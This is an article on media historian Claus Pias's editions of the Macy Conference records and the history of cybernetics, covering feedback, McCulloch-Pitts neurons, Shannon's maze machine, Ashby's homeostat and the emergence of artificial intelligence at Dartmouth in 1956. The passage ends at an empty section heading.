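# Claus Pias's history of cybernetics and the debates on intelligent machines

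## Claus Pias and the records of the Macy Conferences

Claus Pias (born 1967) is a German media historian who edited the transactions of the Macy Conferences, ten closed meetings of scientists and scholars held between 1946 and 1953. Cybernetics, the postwar science of control and communication in animals, machines and societies, took shape at these meetings. Its founders hoped to describe a nervous system, a self-steering weapon and an economy in the same terms.

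The central concept for the participants at the Macy Conferences was feedback. A system with feedback returns its output to its input and can therefore correct its own behaviour, as a thermostat does when it measures the temperature of the room it heats. The participants also argued throughout the conferences about the difference between digital and analog. A digital device uses separate states, such as on and off, while an analog device uses quantities that vary continuously, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer.

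The meetings bear on three current debates about artificial intelligence: what machine intelligence is, where AI came from, and whether people can keep directing it. Researchers in the third debate often speak of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Pias has written at length about the history behind all three debates but very little about AI itself.

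Pias studied electrical engineering at Aachen, then philosophy, German literature and art history at Bonn and Bochum, according to Leuphana University's profile *Prof. Dr. Claus Pias*. His doctorate, which Monoskop's *Claus Pias* dates to 2000, was on the prehistory of the computer game. After posts in Bochum and Vienna, he moved in 2010 to Leuphana University in Lüneburg, where he holds the chair for the history and epistemology of media. There he directed a research group on computer simulation, a subject close to his work on cybernetics. In his essay *The Age of Cybernetics*, which introduces the English edition of the transactions, he counts simulation among cybernetics' most important legacies to science.

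### How the meetings worked

The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, which mainly supported medical research, paid for the conferences. Frank Fremont-Smith, nicknamed "Mr. Interdisciplinary Conference", organised them for the foundation, and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired the discussions and advised on the science. For the first three years the meetings were titled "Circular Causal, and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a regular participant, published his book *Cybernetics* in 1948. The physicist Heinz von Foerster then proposed adding "Cybernetics" to the start of the conference title, as Umpleby (2008) recounts in *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States*.

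Much of Pias's account of the organisation comes from McCulloch's papers, which he used for the second volume of his German edition. According to Pias (2004) in *Cybernetics*, McCulloch assembled the group as if at a drawing board, with three mathematicians, three physiologists, three psychiatrists, three sociologists, three psychologists, and so on. He considered a recommendation only if it kept this balance, and he turned away outsiders who asked to attend. When the organisers considered admitting someone, they wrote memoranda on the candidate that Pias thinks were exact enough for a civil service appointment.

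McCulloch also wanted famous people to take part, but several declined in 1953. Bertrand Russell found the project exceedingly interesting but was too tired for a pleasure trip to America. Albert Einstein replied that cybernetics was no doubt a new branch of applied mathematics and would give specialists an important tool, but that he knew it only superficially. Pias reads this as a charming way of playing down a grand theory. Alan Turing, who had every reason to be interested, said that he disliked travel, that term was starting and that he would probably not get permission. Pias suspects official secrecy behind the last excuse.

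Before the first meeting, in March 1946, the organisers had decided that they wanted a common theory to cover the new computers, recent neurophysiology, and a vaguer area made up of psychiatry, anthropology and sociology. They paired the talks. John von Neumann spoke on digital computers, and the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó supplied the biological analogy. Wiener spoke on goal-seeking machines, and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth supplied the biological analogy for those. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson explained why the social sciences needed theory, and the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop drew comparisons with physics. At the end the group applied the mathematical theory of games to a collection of problems from psychology and psychiatry. McCulloch thought that the agenda needed no explanation. It shows that the organisers had put computers and brains side by side before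 the discussion began, so the meetings are poor evidence that people from separate fields arrived at the comparison independently.

### The editions, and five meetings without transcripts

Pias published the records twice, first in a two-volume German edition, *Cybernetics | Kybernetik*. The first volume (2003) contains the transactions, and the second (2004) contains essays by historians and media theorists, reprints of two founding papers from 1943, and a large selection of letters, agendas and reviews. A single English volume of more than 700 pages followed in 2016. It includes the transactions and a new introductory essay by Pias, but not the supplementary material from the second German volume.

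Full transactions exist only for the last five of the ten Macy Conferences, held from 1949 to 1953. The foundation's editors first published them between 1950 and 1955. Umpleby, a cybernetician who studied with some of the people he writes about, also records that only these five conferences produced written proceedings. The back cover of Pias's *Cybernetics* (2016) and Leuphana's catalogue entry both wrongly state that the book contains the complete transcripts of all ten. The title page is also misleading, and library cataloguers have noted that the 2016 edition's subtitle should give the years as 1949 to 1953.

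For the years 1946 to 1948, historians have to rely on agendas, correspondence and McCulloch's own account of the first three meetings. This gap matters because the group formed in those years. Historians cannot look up, for example, what von Neumann and Lorente de Nó thought of each other's comparisons in March 1946.

### From shorthand to dialogue

The surviving transcripts should also be read with caution. They read like live conversation, with interruptions, first names and jokes. McCulloch told a correspondent in January 1953 that the participants fought "in our shirt sleeves", but that nothing went to print until each man had reviewed his own remarks and struck out the more objectionable phrases. The transcripts then went through a good deal of editing.

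Von Foerster, who edited the volumes, described this work in a draft foreword of December 1951. Stenographers had taken down the early discussions in shorthand, and the editors had to arrange, smooth, clarify and condense the result into fluent speech. Von Foerster wanted to keep some of the jokes and sharp remarks, which he compared to enzymes because they helped along reactions that would otherwise have stayed inert. In September 1949 John Stroud, a participant, had urged the editors to use tape recorders and offered to bring his own if necessary. Once they had recordings, the editors noticed how much the written page lost, such as tone, gesture, smiles, and which person a speaker turned to face. They also took an interest in the seating, and a sketch of who sat where at the sixth conference survives among von Foerster's papers.

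Readers at the time saw almost none of this. Von Foerster's co-editors, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber and the anthropologist Margaret Mead, thoroughly rewrote his foreword. When Teuber returned it in February 1952, he asked von Foerster whether he still recognised it as his child.

Pias calls the conferences, in their printed form, an invention and an enormous poetic achievement, and he means this as praise. He also finds in the deleted pages the beginnings of "second-order cybernetics", the name von Foerster gave in the 1970s to the study of observers as parts of the systems they observe. The field would take another two decades to develop the idea. In the foreword that Teuber and Mead took apart, von Foerster had looked at a group of cyberneticians as a cybernetician would, as a system in which weak signals (a glance, a tone of voice) steer much stronger ones. Pias's claim rests on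 this one unpublished draft, and he offers it with some reserve ("if one wants to go that far"). The more modest point, that the transcripts are not a direct record of how these people reasoned aloud, is hard to dispute, because the speakers trimmed the text and the editors composed it.

### Shared models and the dispute with Heims

The same draft foreword supplies the best evidence for Pias's main thesis, that the participants shared a set of models but no common doctrine. Von Foerster wrote that after six years the group had developed no jargon of its own. Its members were conducting "an experiment with a set of conceptual models" that seemed useful in every field and that became a means of communication once people shared them. They had not come together to understand one another's disciplines better, to analyse one body of material or to solve one problem. Pias describes the result as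 a paradox in which people at the meetings understood each other even when they did not, because they were using the same models. The three he names are a logical calculus of nerve cells, a statistical theory of information and a theory of goal-directed behaviour through feedback.

Other testimony supports him. Mead recalled in 1968 that the group had hoped for a language abstract enough to cross the boundaries between disciplines, but "the whole thing fragmented". Umpleby concludes that the founders never agreed on fundamentals. Reviewers of the published volumes, whose notices Pias collected, mostly called them "stimulating" and then listed the papers, since they could not find the idea that connected them. But McCulloch, the chairman, closed the last volume with a summary of the points of agreement from the previous nine conferences, which suggests that he, at least, believed the group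 had something like a common position. One of the points Pias takes from this summary is that the group had considered Turing's universal machine as a "model" of the brain, though members could have agreed to use that model without agreeing on how much of the brain it captures.

Pias developed this reading partly against the historian Steve Heims, who followed cybernetics into the social sciences in *The Cybernetics Group: Constructing a Social Science for Postwar America* (1991). According to Fredrikzon's (2021) review of *Cybernetics*, Heims held that cybernetics had distorted and oversimplified other fields and lacked the tools to make a lasting contribution to them.

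Pias calls the book valuable but says its subtitle is only partly right. He concedes that from the beginning some people were interested in cybernetics as a model for steering society, the economy and politics, or for "machines à gouverner" (governing machines), a phrase the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle coined in 1948. He adds that the CIA demonstrably paid attention, though nobody is likely to reconstruct exactly how. But he thinks interest during the Macy years was as broad as the 1946 agenda. Most publications of the period dealt with medicine and computing, and the reviews appeared mainly in medical journals, from the *Archives of Internal Medicine* to the *Southern Medical Journal*.

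The reviews are weaker evidence for Pias's view than the tables of contents, because a medical foundation had sponsored the volumes and, as he remarks, medical attention was to be expected. Of the roughly thirty presentations in the transactions for 1949 to 1953, only a handful deal with social life: Mead on learning unfamiliar languages, Bateson on humour in communication, and Alex Bavelas on how groups solve problems. Most of the rest concern nerves, memory, perception, language or machines, and one is about learning in the octopus. "Constructing a social science" is therefore a poor description of what the group did in the second half of the series. The first half is harder to judge, because Bateson's plea for social theory was on the first agenda and the meetings at which the group might have pursued it have no transcripts.

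A count of topics would also not answer Heims's complaint, which was about what happened to the social sciences once they took up cybernetic concepts. Fredrikzon observes that Pias, rather than contesting Heims's arguments in detail, focuses on the group's large claims about what exists and what can be known, and above all on its arguments about the digital and the analog. Fredrikzon also detects regret in Pias that such an ambitious science later shrank to improving machines and programs. This sympathy matters because an editor who admires his subjects' boldness has less reason than Heims to dwell on the damage.

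### What Pias has said about AI

Pias appears to have made no extended statement on AI risk. No title in Leuphana University's list of his publications concerns it, and he has made few public appearances on AI. In December 2024 he sat on a panel in Lüneburg with the media scholar Simon Roloff, the computer scientist and philosopher Stefan Ullrich and the education researcher Dan Verständig. The university's announcement, *What is AI Literacy?* (2024), lists the organisers' questions: what borrowing the word "literacy" for skills with AI implies, who decides which of those skills matter, and what role a university should play. It does not give Pias's answers.

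Two older items are less relevant than they sound. Pias gave the talk "In Defense of Cybernetics" in March 2005 at a conference on the theme of defence in Irvine, California, according to Leuphana University's entry *In Defense of Cybernetics. A Reminiscence* (2005). The talk is a historical reminiscence and long predates the present argument about AI. The title of a thirty-page contribution to a 2017 Berlin collection is a remark about a contradiction in cybernetics, which removed the human being from the centre of knowledge while celebrating a new humanism. That contradiction matters to any argument about keeping people in charge of machines, but the remark is about cybernetics.

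His recent work has mostly concerned history and organisation. In April 2025 he took part in a workshop whose programme, Leuphana University's *Cybernetics and Organization* (2025), does not mention AI, and in June 2026 he taught at a summer academy on how historians divide the past into periods. According to Leuphana University, from 2021 to 2025 he helped to lead a study of data infrastructure, part of a federally funded project that compared China's social credit system with scoring in the West. That project concerned automated judgements about people, which is closer to current worries about AI than most of his work.

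In his introductory essay of 2016, Pias also treats the cybernetics of the 1950s and 1960s as the groundwork of today's digital culture, and remarks in a note that fantasies of the 1960s were being revived in the idea of "big data". He worries most about how people will experience time. He suspects that where machines predict continuously and in real time, people's memories and expectations will merge into a single, expanded present. He does not discuss systems that escape their makers' control.

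The closest Pias has come to the AI debates is an essay he wrote with his Lüneburg colleague Jan Müggenburg on a controversy of the 1960s. *Blöde Sklaven oder lebhafte Artefakte?* (in English, "Witless slaves or lively artifacts?") examines what people around American cybernetics expected automation to do to human freedom. Other scholars connect cybernetics to the present more directly. In an interview with Jacobsen (2026), the philosopher Anna-Verena Nosthoff uses cybernetics to explain a time in which, according to the headline, people sense that they can decide less and less (*Menschen spüren, dass sie immer weniger entscheiden können*).

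## Neurons, learning machines and purpose, 1943 to 1953

Pias thinks three models held cybernetics together. Two of them, a logic of nerve cells and a theory of purpose, come from papers published in 1943. The five people who wrote those papers all attended the first Macy Conference, according to the attendance list of the American Society for Cybernetics. The third model, a mathematical theory of information, came in 1948 from Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who joined the meetings later as a guest.

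### The nerve cell as a logical switch

McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts drastically simplified the neuron. In each short interval, their model neuron either fires or does not, and it fires when the number of active inputs reaches a fixed threshold. A neuron with two inputs and a threshold of 2 fires only when both inputs are active, which is the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 1, it fires when at least one input is active, which is OR. An inhibitory input, which blocks firing whenever it is active, makes NOT possible.

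Networks of these cells can compute any expression built from the three operations. "A or B but not both", for example, takes three cells. The first computes OR, the second computes AND, and the third fires when it receives a signal from the OR cell and none from the AND cell.

Loops give such a network a memory. If a neuron with a threshold of 1 sends its output back to its own input, a single pulse from outside makes it fire in every later interval. The firing records that a pulse arrived, but not when.

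Pias draws three consequences from the model. First, a function of the nervous system can be understood simply by treating it as Boolean algebra (the algebra of true and false) in physical form, with brain tissue as one rather untidy example. Second, the same notation describes synapses, vacuum tubes, switches or ink on paper, so a theory of nerves can also serve as a plan for building machines. Von Neumann used it this way for the digital computer. Third, and most boldly, if all neural activity is logic, then people know whatever they know by logical operations, and an engineer could design a network to think any conceivable thought.

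This goes further than the mathematics, because McCulloch and Pitts showed that a network exists for any behaviour that someone can specify in the right logical form, which leaves open whether anyone can specify a given thought. At the Hixon Symposium, a 1948 meeting on the brain in California, von Neumann accepted that a finite network could do anything a person could describe completely and unambiguously. But he suspected that for a skill such as seeing that two shapes are alike, the shortest complete description might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. An engineer would then have to know that wiring before the theory was of any help. Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015) traces the decline of cybernetics partly to the limits that von Neumann found in these networks as a model of the brain.

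### Information without meaning

Shannon measured information by the uncertainty that a message removes. His unit, the bit, is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The toss of a fair coin yields 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely directions yields 2. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields about 0.47 bits per toss on average, because the result is easier to predict. The measure depends on how probable the symbols are, not on what they mean. In *Claus Pias on First-Order Cybernetics*, Shapiro quotes Pias's name for it, a "stochastic theory of the symbolic", which means a theory of symbols as chance events.

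In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch applied the theory to thinking. He argued that knowledge, conversation and even invention obey a law that information cannot increase as it passes through brains or computing machines. If so, it is hard to see how a machine could become better at something than the person who designed it.

### Purpose as the correction of error

Scientists had long distrusted explanations by purpose, because a goal lies in the future and cannot cause what happens now. In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which a system registers the gap between its present state and its goal and acts to reduce it. The gap exists in the present, so the explanation needs no influence from the future.

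Suppose that a system corrects a fraction *k* of its error at each step. The new error is then (1 − *k*) times the old one:

| *k* | Error at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1 | Settles smoothly |
| 1.5 | 4, −2, 1 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | 4, −4, 4 | Swings for ever |
| 2.5 | 4, −6, 9 | Swings more and more widely |

The 1943 paper compared the growing swings to a tremor in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further to each side until the water spills. Physicians call this an intention tremor because, as Pias notes, it occurs only during voluntary movement. This fits the theory, since a movement without a goal has no error to overcorrect.

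Delay can cause the same problem. With *k* = 1 and no delay, a single step removes the whole error. If each correction instead uses the error from one step earlier, the error runs 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0, 4 and never settles.

Prediction is one remedy for delay. A cat leaps to where the mouse will be, and an anti-aircraft gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be, over a much greater distance. Malapi-Nelson reports that a shell could take up to 20 seconds to reach the aircraft's height, by which time the aircraft might be two miles further on. Existing predictors worked against bombers on straight courses but did badly against fighters that dodged. Wiener and Bigelow tried to estimate an aircraft's future position statistically from its past positions. Later writers hoped to use prediction to steer whole societies.

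The historian Peter Galison thinks this wartime origin damaged the theory. He argued in "The Ontology of the Enemy" (1994) that Wiener treated the enemy pilot and his aircraft as a single mechanism, then extended this picture to people in general. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles writes in *Detoxifying Cybernetics* (2022) that for Galison and the critic Donna Haraway, the war work left cybernetics with a "toxic association".

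The mathematics of overcorrection is the same for a patient as for a gun, so the theory's origin in gunnery does not make it false. Galison's criticism is stronger when applied to what the model omits. A gunner needs to know where the pilot will go, but not the pilot's reasons for going there. Similarly, the 1943 definition explains how a system pursues a goal, but not how anyone comes to have a goal or gives one up.

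### Shannon's maze-solving machine

At the eighth conference, in March 1951, Shannon demonstrated a learning machine in which two motors moved a metal finger through a maze of 25 squares with movable partitions. Popular accounts usually describe an electric mouse instead. Sugimoto (2010), in *クロード・シャノンの迷路探索機* ("Claude Shannon's maze-solving machines"), explains that Shannon built two devices around 1950. *Life* magazine made the mouse famous, but Shannon's published paper describes the earlier machine with the finger.

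Electrical relays stored the direction in which the finger had last left each square. Storing one of four directions takes 2 bits, or two on-off relays, so fifty relays could hold a route through the whole maze. While exploring, the machine tried the directions in a fixed rotation until the finger found an opening, and it overwrote a square's stored direction each time the finger left that square. After the finger reached the goal, the machine could run again from any square it had visited by following the stored directions.

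This rule avoids every dead end. The stored direction always leads to a square that the finger left later in the search, so the route cannot return to a square it has already passed.

The guarantee fails if someone moves the partitions, because the relays may then hold directions from two different mazes. Shannon described the finger running repeatedly from A to B to C to D and back to A. He called this a "singing condition", the engineers' term for a circuit that howls because it amplifies its own output. Gerard called it a neurosis. Shannon had already built in a circuit he called antineurotic, which stopped the loop after a set number of moves and returned the machine to exploring.

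The joke had a serious side, because McCulloch had argued in *Physiological Processes Underlying Psychoneuroses* that if animals and machines work in the same way, they ought to suffer from the same diseases, those common to all circular mechanisms. Shannon's machine shows that a circular mechanism can get stuck in this way, but it is not evidence that neurotic patients are stuck for the same reason, since Shannon knew the position of every relay and no psychiatrist had comparable knowledge of a patient.

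Learning a maze did not require artificial neurons either, since Shannon's machine did it without any. Marvin Minsky, later a founder of artificial intelligence, recalls in an interview for Web of Stories that he built a simulated rat from forty artificial nerve cells wired at random. It learned a copy of Shannon's maze. An observer could not have told from the two performances alone which machine resembled a brain inside.

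### Ashby's homeostat and the mechanical chess player

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby brought a more general idea of learning to the ninth conference in March 1952. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) took as fact that the nervous system adapts, assumed that it is a mechanism, and tried to show how both could be true.

Ashby's homeostat consisted of four connected units. Each had a pivoted magnet whose position controlled the current the unit sent to the others, so a push on one magnet disturbed all four. If a magnet swung beyond a set limit, a switch in its unit stepped to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switches kept stepping until one of the 390,625 (25⁴) possible combinations brought every magnet back to the centre. If Ashby reversed a connection, the homeostat would usually find a new combination that worked.

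Bigelow doubted that the homeostat had anything to do with the nervous system. It might be a beautiful replica of something, he said, but heaven only knew what. The doubt was reasonable because the homeostat adapted without building up knowledge. It kept only its current setting and lost an old solution as soon as it moved on to a new one, whereas Shannon's relays kept a record of the maze.

At the same conference Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He excluded machines that win by calculation alone. If the designer could see only three moves ahead, so could the machine, and it would have to win by judging positions better than the designer knew how to. The website ashby.info lists both of his contributions to the transactions, "Homeostasis" and "Mechanical Chess Player", and a longer article on the chess question in a philosophy journal the same year.

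Ashby thought this was possible. A source of random events, such as a Geiger counter, could generate rules of play that the designer had never considered, and the machine could keep the ones that won games. This is compatible with McCulloch's law, because the additional information comes from the random source and the results of the games.

Ashby had removed an objection in principle, but his method would take too long to be practical for chess. The homeostat had fewer than 400,000 combinations to search, whereas Shannon estimated the number of possible chess games at about 10¹²⁰, and a blind search among strategies for such a game would never finish. Programs that learn by playing against themselves have since outplayed their designers at chess, but they search in a far more directed way than Ashby proposed.

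### The dispute over the digital brain

The group never settled an argument that underlay these demonstrations, about whether the brain is digital or analog. According to NeMe's *Digital and Analog*, the mathematicians, above all von Neumann, tended to see it as digital, while the psychologists leaned towards analog. At the fourth conference, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had defended a continuous model of perception, which the participants debated at length.

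At the seventh conference in March 1950, the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard reopened the question with *Some of the Problems Concerning Digital Notions in the Central Nervous System*. He complained that the group had first discussed ideas in an "as if" spirit and had then started talking as though they were true. A nerve impulse is all-or-nothing, but the chemical and electrical conditions that help determine whether a cell fires vary continuously. Gerard thought both kinds of process mattered and saw no reason to treat the digital kind as much more important.

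Pias calls von Neumann the staunchest defender of the digital and quotes his statement from the Hixon Symposium that he would consider organisms "as if they were purely digital automata". The quotation supports a weaker claim, since von Neumann granted in the same lecture that organisms are partly digital and partly analog, and he adopted the simplification to make the mathematics manageable. Gerard's complaint applies better to people who treated the simplification as fact.

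Bateson wanted the group to clarify its vocabulary. He pointed out that its members contrasted "analogic" with "digital" and also "continuous" with "discontinuous", and it was unclear whether these were the same distinction. McCulloch defined the terms by how a device represents a number. A digital device uses a number of things, as when a farmer drops a pebble in a jug for each sheaf of grain, and an analog device uses an amount of something, such as a voltage. The historian Haigh, in *Defining Digitalities I*, describes an older meaning, in which engineers called a machine analog because its internal structure modeled the problem. A model can have separate parts, so "analog" in this sense is not the opposite of "digital". People at the 1950 conference raised this objection, and Kline (2019), in *Inventing an analog past and a digital future in computing*, asks why engineers ignored it.

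Wiener argued that nothing in nature jumps from 0 to 1 without passing through the values between, so people who build a digital device have to agree to ignore the transition. For example, an engineer might count any voltage below 1 volt as "off" and any above 4 volts as "on", and design the circuit so that nothing depends on a voltage in between. Bigelow called the region between the two states "forbidden ground". The media theorist Bernhard Siegert, in an interview excerpted in Active Archives' *Black boxing conversion*, concludes that the digital had to be created by a declaration, almost a legal act.

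During the discussion of Gerard's paper, McCulloch cut the talk short with the words "no, not now". Pias remarks that this is supposedly the only time McCulloch felt it necessary to do so. That claim covers only the edited transcripts, however. Pias thinks the whole cybernetic way of talking was at risk whenever someone had good reasons to prefer an analog or mixed model.

### Whether all three models presuppose the digital

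Fredrikzon considers Pias's most important claim to be that all three models depend on the digital. The McCulloch-Pitts neuron is digital by definition. The claim is harder to apply to Shannon's theory, because although he measured information in bits, he also covered continuous signals in his 1948 paper and calculated how much information a noisy continuous channel can carry.

The claim is wrong as a description of feedback devices. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, McCulloch and Pitts themselves treated James Watt's governor as the first machine with a purpose. It regulates a steam engine with spinning weights that rise and fall continuously. The wartime gun predictors were analog too. The homeostat was mixed, since its magnets and currents varied continuously while its switches moved in separate steps. The table above uses numbered steps only for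 convenience, because a system can also correct its error continuously.

A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. To treat a brain, a computer and a steam engine as examples of one theory, the group had to describe them without reference to their materials, and logic and bits offered a common notation for doing so. On this reading, combining the models required the digital, although feedback did not. Other historians place the divide between analog and digital differently. *Seminarplan Kybernetik* (2025), the plan of a German university course, presents the change from cybernetics to artificial intelligence as a change from analog to digital.

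### The cybernetic illusion

Pias's argument about illusion starts from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that knowledge needs both the senses, which supply impressions, and reason, which orders them. Kant thought people inevitably reason beyond anything they could experience, as when they argue about the universe as a whole. The resulting illusion persists even after someone has explained it, just as a straight stick in water still looks bent. The French thinker Michel Foucault argued that another illusion took hold in the late eighteenth century, when scholars made the human being both an object of study and the foundation of all knowledge.

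Pias (2005), in *Analog, digital, and the cybernetic illusion*, compares the analog to the senses and the digital to reason. Together the two produce an illusion, which cyberneticians who favoured the digital tried to escape. If thinking is switching, a theory of knowledge can start from circuits instead of the human being. Pias argues that the Macy group in this way anticipated Foucault, who in 1966 imagined the figure of man disappearing like a face drawn in sand.

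Pias thinks the attempt replaced the old illusion with a new one. Fredrikzon explains that, for Pias, treating people and the world as digital machines required a strategic forgetting of whatever lies between the separate states, and so of the material side of things. Wiener's point about transitions suggests a further problem, though this is an inference and not Pias's wording. If people have to decide what counts as 0 and 1, human judgement is already part of the theory that was supposed to do without it. The argument works against those who said the brain is digital, but it has little force against von Neumann, who said openly that he was simplifying.

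In the 2016 essay Pias uses the phrase differently, for the expanded present that he suspects machine prediction will produce.

Hayles also objects that the digital picture left something out, in her case the body. In *Boundary Disputes* (1994) she looked for the origins of virtual reality in early cybernetics, and in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) she argued that the Macy group helped make information seem independent of any physical form. But a message always needs a medium, and a mind has only been found in a living body. She also denies that this outcome was inevitable. At the eighth conference, the British physicist Donald MacKay presented an alternative approach in which information includes the change a message makes in its receiver. Information in this sense was much harder to measure than in Shannon's, and Shannon's approach prevailed.

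She also argues that feedback should have led cyberneticians to study themselves as part of the systems they described, and that they could not tolerate this. Eglash agrees that feedback and this kind of self-study are closely related, but calls her portrait of the group "a poorly fabricated target". Von Foerster tried to describe the group in this way and his co-editors deleted the attempt, which partly supports each of them.

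## How artificial intelligence separated from cybernetics, 1955 to 1975

Two years after the last Macy Conference, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work on thinking machines. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where John McCarthy taught mathematics. Marvin Minsky was then a junior fellow at Harvard. The other two were Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design an early IBM computer.

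### The Dartmouth proposal

The 1955 "Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Von Neumann worried that the shortest description of a skill such as seeing might be the brain's own wiring. The words "in principle" allow for this, since a very long description would still count. But the proposers also expected a significant advance within one summer, which required descriptions short enough for someone to write down. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of existing computers.

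One of the seven topics was "neuron nets". The proposers asked how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. They credited Pitts and McCulloch, among others, with partial results and called for more theory. Two of the four had worked on the question. Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on neural nets, and Rochester had simulated nerve nets on computers to test theories about the brain.

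The proposers also guessed that creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking in having a little randomness, guided by intuition. Ashby's proposed chess player had relied on a similar idea. Another topic was the efficiency of calculation. The proposers called a problem well-defined if a machine can test whether an answer is correct. A machine can solve such a problem by trying every possible answer, but this is usually far too slow.

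Much of the agenda therefore came from cybernetics, although the word does not appear in the proposal's joint text. The foundation granted $7,500, half of what the four had requested.

### Who came in 1956

The Dartmouth workshop ran for about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August 1956, according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. She works mainly from the notes of Ray Solomonoff, a young researcher who was the only person besides McCarthy and Minsky to stay the whole time, and she acknowledges that this gives a "Ray's eye view". His list of attendees has twenty entries, but usually only three to eight people came to a daily session.

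Four of the twenty had taken part in the Macy Conferences: Shannon, McCulloch, Bigelow and Ashby. MacKay was on the list of expected participants but did not come. Wiener is not on Ray Solomonoff's list.

On 23 July Ashby described his homeostat, which stepped through random settings until it became stable. The notes of two listeners record two faults. The machine did not remember earlier solutions, and the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of units. Ten units, instead of Ashby's four, would have about 95 trillion combinations of settings. McCarthy thought the only real problem was how to speed up such searches. Ray Solomonoff noted that Ashby agreed but had fewer ideas about how to do it.

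Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a more promising answer in the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with J. C. Shaw to search for proofs of theorems in mathematical logic. It rearranged symbols, using rules of thumb to decide which steps to try. Solomonoff reports that researchers consider the introduction of this symbolic approach a main result of the summer, because it displaced the modelling of brains. Minsky switched to the symbolic approach, though he credited Ray Solomonoff and not Newell and Simon. He recalled that Ray's ideas about machines that learn by manipulating symbols "completely replaced my older approach", which had been to make neural networks learn.

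The group found no common project. McCarthy proposed chess, and Minsky strongly opposed it. Ray Solomonoff listed getting an idea of "how poor most thought in this field is" among the benefits of the summer.

### Why McCarthy avoided the word "cybernetics"

McCarthy gave two accounts of how he chose the name "artificial intelligence", both about thirty years later. McCarthy (1987) wrote *The Dartmouth Conference* from memory, without checking documents. He recalled that he and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*. Shannon wanted a modest title that did not mention machine intelligence, and McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian. McCarthy therefore wanted the summer project's name to state its goal openly, or as he put it, "to nail the flag to the mast".

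McCarthy gives the second account in his review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He says that one of his reasons for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" was to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. The two accounts are compatible, since he presents this as only one of his reasons.

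Pias thinks the theory of the Macy group depended on the digital, while McCarthy rejected cybernetics for being too analog. McCarthy's description fits Wiener's gun predictors and much of the homeostat, but it does not fit the McCulloch-Pitts neuron, which is a digital switch, or von Neumann, who helped design digital computers.

McCarthy draws a second, sharper distinction in the same review. He says that Dartmouth was the first meeting to emphasise programming computers, rather than building special machines, as the key to AI. He says that Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay did not think in those terms. Turing had, in a 1950 article, but when McCarthy later asked a panel on the field's history who had read it early in their AI work, nobody had.

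### Break or continuity

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, a dissertation at Simon Fraser University, Lo (2024) turns this distinction into a history of two entangled traditions. One is universal computing, which Lo traces from Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century designs to Turing's proof that a single machine can imitate any other, given its description. The other is cybernetics, whose members built machines mainly to learn about living things. The editors of the Macy transactions wrote that a model is useful even when it breaks down, because the failure shows where it differs from an organism. AI researchers, by contrast, consider a program that behaves intelligently a success even if no brain works that way.

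The contrast fits the homeostat and most later AI, but several people at Dartmouth fit both sides. Rochester used computers to test theories of the brain, and McCarthy says that Newell and Simon worked on AI both as computer science and as psychology. Lo also claims that all the participants acknowledged Turing's influence, which is hard to reconcile with the answers McCarthy got from his panel. Universal computing did not develop separately from cybernetics either. A column in *Communications of the ACM* points out that people saw the modern computer itself as a thinking machine, within the mix of ideas that became cybernetics.

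Lo also criticises Pias for presenting cybernetics as a universal theory, citing the quarrels in the transactions and McCulloch's recollection that some participants at the first five meetings "left in tears, never to return". This is a fair objection to Pias's more sweeping claims. But Pias also holds that the group shared models without sharing a doctrine, which is consistent with their quarrels.

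Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, used unpublished archives to study what he calls the complex relationships among the three fields. Automata studies, the mathematical theory of abstract machines, connected the other two. McCarthy co-edited the volume that disappointed him, which contained work by Ashby and von Neumann. It appeared in 1956, so he was still helping to publish work in the old field while he was proposing a new one.

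Hui (2024), in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, counts AI among the continuations of the cybernetic project and treats Dartmouth as a response to the aftermath of the Macy Conferences. AI did keep the questions and several of the people, but Hui understates how much the method changed once researchers expected the answer to be a program rather than a circuit. Minsky illustrates both the continuity and the change. He told McCarthy that neither Wiener nor von Neumann had influenced him, but he acknowledged McCulloch and Pitts, and he gave up their kind of model after the summer of 1956.

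### The decline of cybernetics

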